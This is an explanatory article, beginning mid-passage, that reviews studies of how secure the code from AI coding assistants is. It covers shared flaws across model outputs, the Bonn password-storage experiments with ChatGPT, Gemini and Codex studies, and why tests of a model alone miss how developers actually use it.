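| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% | 10.0% |

Mahmud and colleagues call this a stable property of the models. The overall rates are stable, but different tasks may have failed each time. If every program had an independent 9% chance of a fault, three sets of this size would typically differ by nearly two points by chance. The failure rates from a model checker, which searches for inputs that would break a program, varied more, by up to 7.6 points for Qwen.

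The study also shows how to compare models with people when the models have more samples. The raw fault rate was 9.3% for the models and 2.6% for human solutions to the same tasks. But each task had up to nine model programs and at most two human ones, and a task's difficulty affected all of its programs. Mahmud and colleagues therefore used a regression that clustered programs by task and adjusted for the share of tests each program passed. Model programs still had about twice the odds of a fault as human ones (odds ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

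### One mistake in many applications

Suppose 5% of login systems have a certain flaw. If 1,000 independent authors each write one, about 50 systems will have it, and the number will be between 36 and 64 in 95% of cases. If model B writes all 1,000 from the same prompt, either none of them or all of them will have the flaw. The average over many prompts is still 5%, but if a company or a whole industry relies on one prompt, every one of its systems could have the flaw.

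Sharing a model doesn't always spread a mistake to most of its users. If the model gives insecure code for a prompt 5% of the time, each user gets a separate sample, and the flaws are scattered much as they would be among independent authors. A mistake reaches most users when the insecure rate for a common request is close to 100%. Codex may be an example, since it used the same low iteration count in all three of Ong and Vikati's Python sessions.

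An attacker who finds a repeated flaw in one application, such as the secret `supersecretkey` from Invicti's tests, can look for it in others. Defenders benefit too, because one search can find every copy.

It also makes prevention easier. To stop 1,000 developers from using MD5, someone has to reach each of them, but a company that corrects its model changes the code that every later user receives. Kordonsky and colleagues suggest that model providers test high-risk features such as authentication for recurring flaws and have the model rewrite code that contains them. But a correction does not repair applications already in use, and people can keep running an old open-weight model for years. An update can also introduce a new flaw for everyone at once.

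### Developers share mistakes too

Developers read the same tutorials and paste the same forum answers, so they are not fully independent authors. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow and found some in 15.4%. Of those apps, 97.9%, or almost 200,000, contained at least one insecure snippet. Fischer and colleagues had identified only 1,161 insecure snippets on the site, so a few authors' mistakes reached many apps.

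*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) reports only 99 vulnerable snippets, about 0.1%, among 72,483 C++ snippets that projects on GitHub had reused. This is a share of snippets, not of the projects that contain them, so it can't be compared directly with the Android figure.

People also make the same mistakes without copying. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers worked separately from the same missile-launch specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents from several companies. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes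 through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs written by people and by models. They collected human solutions to three old programming puzzles and generated new ones with 14 models. They paired programs from the same source and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. The table shows how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program, for groups with the same average failure rate.

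| Puzzle | Average failure rate | If failures were independent | Human pairs | Model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 330 | 657 |

Every pair is far from independent, and neither source is consistently better. But the table compares programs from many people with programs from 14 models, so it does not show what happens when everyone uses the same model.

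Nogueira and colleagues measured that part of the difference by combining five programs at a time and letting the majority decide the result of each test. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved 24%. Together, the two studies suggest that samples from one model share more mistakes than separate developers do, and that the difference is one of degree. But both studies looked at wrong answers, and security flaws may overlap more or less than wrong answers do.

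For password storage, the comparison has data for human developers but not for models. All 20 uninstructed Bonn students made the same mistake of leaving the passwords in plain text. The freelancers given a security instruction made more varied mistakes. Sixteen of their 21 first submissions lacked a password hashing function with a random salt, and two of those 16 picked at random would have the same type of mistake only 15% of the time. Evaluators could calculate the same percentage for a model by giving it the freelancers' task many times.

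## What happens when developers use the assistants?

An insecure rate describes the code a model writes. The developer then decides what to ask next, which parts of the answer to keep and when to stop, so the submitted code can be better or worse than the model's first answer. It was mostly worse in a small set of screen recordings from 2023. ChatGPT recommended a password hashing function to four students who had been told to use AI and store passwords securely, but only one of them submitted code that scored 6 on the 0–7 security scale.

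The recordings come from Yardim and colleagues, who repeated the Bonn password task to find out whether AI assistants had changed the results. Naiakshina, who led the original studies, was part of the team.

### The password task with AI assistants

Twenty-one students did the university task in a laboratory in 2023, and 80 freelancers from the job site Upwork did the photo-sharing version in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They asked one group to use any AI tool, one to store the passwords securely, and one to do both, and gave the fourth no extra instruction. The 2024 freelancers, unlike those in 2019, knew they were in a study. The researchers asked those who submitted plain-text storage to fix it.

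The table shows the freelancers' first submissions, with 20 people in each group.

| Instruction | Mean score | Scores of 6 | Plain text | Said they used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| Store securely | 4.0 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Both | 3.3 | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. The weakest of these four results, between the group given both instructions and the group given neither, was only just significant (p = 0.048 after correction for multiple comparisons). The instruction to use AI made no significant difference, with or without the security instruction.

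The plain-text column adds up to 41. The study's text gives seven for the last group, but the table of individual results shows six, and only six fits the total Yardim and colleagues report. Some of the 41 had probably used Base64. Six freelancers declined to revise their code, and the results list Base64 for all six. Three of them were confident they had encrypted the passwords.

Without a security instruction, developers left passwords unprotected about as often as they had before AI assistants. In 2019, 16 of the 21 uninstructed freelancers submitted plain text or Base64, compared with 15 of 20 in 2024. Using an assistant did not visibly help. Across the two groups without the security instruction, 17 of the 20 AI users with working code stored passwords in plain text, as did 15 of the 18 non-users. In the two groups with the instruction, 31 of 40 developers said they would have stored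 the passwords securely without it.

### Two paths from a good suggestion to a bad program

One of the students was instructed to use AI but was given no instruction about security. The student asked ChatGPT about password validation, and the reply included bcrypt among its suggestions for making the program work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt. In the interview, the student claimed not to have been aware of security but said the same task would have been different in a company. The submitted program scored 0, although anyone grading ChatGPT's reply would have found bcrypt in it.

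Another student had both instructions and asked ChatGPT how to hash passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt and supplied secure code, but the student could not import the bcrypt library. The student then wrote, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT answered with unsalted SHA-256, which the student submitted, scoring 2.

Java did not require a fast hash, because its standard library includes PBKDF2. A third student asked for secure storage and received PBKDF2 code from ChatGPT, but then changed it and submitted it with only 1,000 iterations. A fourth student also received a bcrypt suggestion and asked for a version in pure Java. ChatGPT responded with SHA-256 code, which included a random salt because the student had asked about salts earlier. This student was one of only two in the study who checked every snippet before using it, but checking did not help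 because the salted SHA-256 code worked.

People can also improve on what a model would have written. The student with the highest score, 7, had no security instruction but read OWASP's cheat sheet and a Stack Overflow thread on password hashing, then asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id" and pasted in the result. The student had already made the most important security decision by choosing the algorithm, and Copilot only had to write the code.

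Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust security suggestions from AI, but most of those who used AI code pasted at least some of it without checking it.

### Did using AI raise the scores?

Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI use improved password storage when developers also had suitable instructions. The next table splits the freelancers' mean first scores by whether they said they had used AI. It leaves out the two programs that did not work.

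| Instruction | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 (6 people) | 1.4 (13) |
| Use AI | 0.4 (14) | 0.0 (5) |
| Store securely | 4.2 (11) | 3.7 (9) |
| Both | 4.6 (13) | 0.9 (7) |

The large gap in the last row is statistically significant, but it is poor evidence that AI caused the higher scores. The researchers randomised the instructions, but the freelancers chose whether to follow them. All seven non-users in that row had disregarded the instruction to use AI, and six had also submitted code that left passwords unprotected despite the security instruction. Some believed their code was already secure, but others may have read the task carelessly. If so, the AI users were the people who followed instructions, and they would probably have scored higher without AI too.

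The group asked only to store passwords securely gives a fairer comparison, because its non-users had not ignored a request to use AI. In that group, the gap between users and non-users is half a point. Comparing whole groups avoids self-selection but reveals little about AI's effect, because the instruction to use AI barely changed how many people used it. Thirteen people used AI in the group given both instructions, and 11 did in the group given only the security instruction.

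Developers who used AI also often submitted insecure code. Of the 13 AI users who had both instructions, eight scored 6, one used bcrypt with only 64 iterations, and four used an unsalted fast hash (SHA-256 in three cases and MD5 in one).

Yardim and colleagues also compare their results with those from 2019 and credit AI for the improvement. The mean first score rose from 0.4 to 1.3 without a security instruction and from 1.8 to 4.0 with one. But people who did not use AI also scored far above the 2019 averages, at 1.4 and 3.7. The newer study's freelancers came from a different website, worked five years later and knew they were in a study, and any of these differences could explain the rise.

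The best evidence that AI helped comes from the revisions. After the researchers asked for secure storage, 12 of the 17 AI users who revised their code reached a score of 6, compared with 7 of the 18 non-users. That gap could still be due to chance, and the survey did not record whether people had used AI for the first version or only for the revision. But the gap is consistent with the recordings, in which ChatGPT usually gave good advice to students who asked about hashing.

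No single insecure rate for ChatGPT could have predicted what its users submitted both with and without a security instruction. Of the 24 AI users with a security instruction, 16 used a password hashing function in their first submission. When Patnaik and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly for secure storage at about the same time, four of its five answers used bcrypt, which is a similar share given the tiny samples. But among the 20 AI users with working code and no security instruction, only two used a password hashing function.

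### What newer tools may change

The assistants in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and most participants who used one chose ChatGPT. The students typically copied code from a chat window into their project, so they could leave out the line that protected the password. A current coding agent writes the whole feature into the project, installs the libraries and runs the result. All 12 sessions in Ong and Vikati's test produced hashed passwords, although nobody asked for hashing. A developer who gives an agent the whole registration task would now have to remove the protection to store passwords in plain text.

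Yardim and colleagues argue that their findings will last because habits change more slowly than tools. That seems right for developers' tendency to think of functionality first, but less so for the rate of plain-text storage, which depended on people assembling the program themselves. Developers can still end up with insecure storage if they forbid new libraries, or if they ask only for a fix to the database code, which may never lead the agent to consider the password. Nobody has yet repeated the Bonn task with the agents of late 2026, so the size of the change is unknown.

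### Gemini helped with passwords but not with most other flaws

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired freelancers to add registration, login and a list of personal links to a Flask website, and asked them all to pay attention to security. They assigned the freelancers to three groups. One used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, then called Gemini Advanced. Of the 159 participants in the analysis, 138 submitted working code. The table shows the share of those programs with each flaw.

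| Flaw | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Database injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Malicious scripts in pages | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Forged requests from other sites | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

In the study by Jost and colleagues, each program received one point for every flaw it avoided. The average score was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant.

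That is correct for the total, but the total gives password storage the same weight as flaws that nearly everyone had. The password-storage flaw appeared in 19 of 47 programs written without AI and 17 of 91 written with it. If Gemini made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 100 studies. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because comparing five flaws makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap by chance. Still, it is the best evidence so far that assistants can help with storage when developers are thinking about security.

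The groups in this comparison may have differed in ways that affected their code. Jost and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to the groups at random. They also removed 30 people who had used the wrong tools, 14 of them from the free Gemini group, and then analysed only working programs. One user of the paid version of Gemini reported that its first answers for registration and login stored passwords in plain text. Another was confused by advice on hashing and form validation and could not implement it properly.

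### Why earlier studies found harm, or no effect

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result in the other direction. The researchers gave short programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students, and let 33 of them use Codex, an early OpenAI model. The next table shows the share of answers that were fully secure.

| Task | With Codex (33) | Without (14) |
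|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text in Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message in Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only, in Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry in JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In Perry and colleagues' study, Codex users did worse on four of the five tasks and were, on average, more confident that their answers were secure. The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds and correcting for multiple tests, the study found no significant difference on any single task, and the combined result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The comparison group had only 14 people, so one person's result changes the group's rate on a task by about seven percentage points.

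*Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) found no such harm. According to Jost and colleagues, 58 students programmed a shopping list in C, and those with another version of Codex produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Perry and colleagues point out that this version was less powerful than theirs. One would normally expect a weaker model to do more damage, so the task is a likelier explanation for the different result. Perry and colleagues' C task was the only one of theirs on which Codex users did not do worse.

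An assistant's effect depends on what people would have done without it, so the same tool can help with one task and do harm on another, even in the same year. For the signing task, Codex often used libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. For the folder task, some people who answered securely had found the necessary check on file paths by searching the web, which Codex users may have been less likely to do. By 2024, assistants had become fairly reliable at suggesting bcrypt for password storage, whereas only a third of the freelancers had stored passwords securely without the help that Geierhaas and colleagues provided.

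The way a study scores programs can also hide an assistant's effect. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to get access to a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which lets a program do this without knowing the user's password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 OAuth programs worked, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But every program the researchers checked misused the security functions in some way, with or without Copilot, so the overall misuse rate cannot show whether Copilot helped with security.

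An earlier test of ChatGPT alone found misuse in every OAuth program. Developers using Copilot had the same rate, but so did developers working without AI, so the match between ChatGPT and the Copilot users may only mean that the task was hard for everyone.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Developers do not always pass a security instruction on to the model. Mousavi and colleagues told all 44 participants that they would evaluate security, but only seven mentioned it in a prompt, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. A benchmark that adds a security reminder to every prompt therefore does not reflect how most of these developers used the assistant, though one that never mentions security would miss the few who did ask for it.

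Most benchmarks also grade the answer to a single request, while Jost and colleagues' participants typically sent Gemini five prompts with the free version and ten with the paid one. The later prompts depend on what went wrong earlier, as the failed bcrypt import showed. This can change which model is safer. The following numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure answers to the first request | 1% | 5% |
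| Insecure answers when the user rules out new libraries | 60% | 10% |
| Insecure programs if 30% of users do so | 19% | 7% |

The last row is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second. Model A looks five times safer in a test of first answers, but its users end up with almost three times as many insecure programs. The calculation assumes that people submit whatever they last received. The real share of users who run into such a problem is unknown and probably varies with the language and project.

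An installation problem can also end harmlessly, or it can distract the developer from a different flaw. In Perry and colleagues' study, one participant received signing code with a missing import, used the error messages to work out which library it needed, and tested that the program ran. The code was insecure from the start, and fixing the import did not change that.

Developers also keep only some of what they receive. In the Gemini study, they reported adopting a little under 60% of its suggestions on average. The submitted code would be about as secure as the suggestions if they chose at random, but a password hash is easy to drop because registration works without it. The student who left out bcrypt kept what the program needed to run. Editing can also make code more secure. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything Codex had written,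 so the people who submitted them had done much of the work themselves.

A final review could catch some of these mistakes. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the Copilot chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. For the encrypted connection, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol version, but it added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases. For OAuth, it advised against storing secrets in files but never mentioned three protections that every program lacked.

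Only two of the 44 developers asked for that review during the study. One got Copilot to restore a certificate check that its first answer had disabled. The other received advice about storing credentials safely but finished the task without acting on it.
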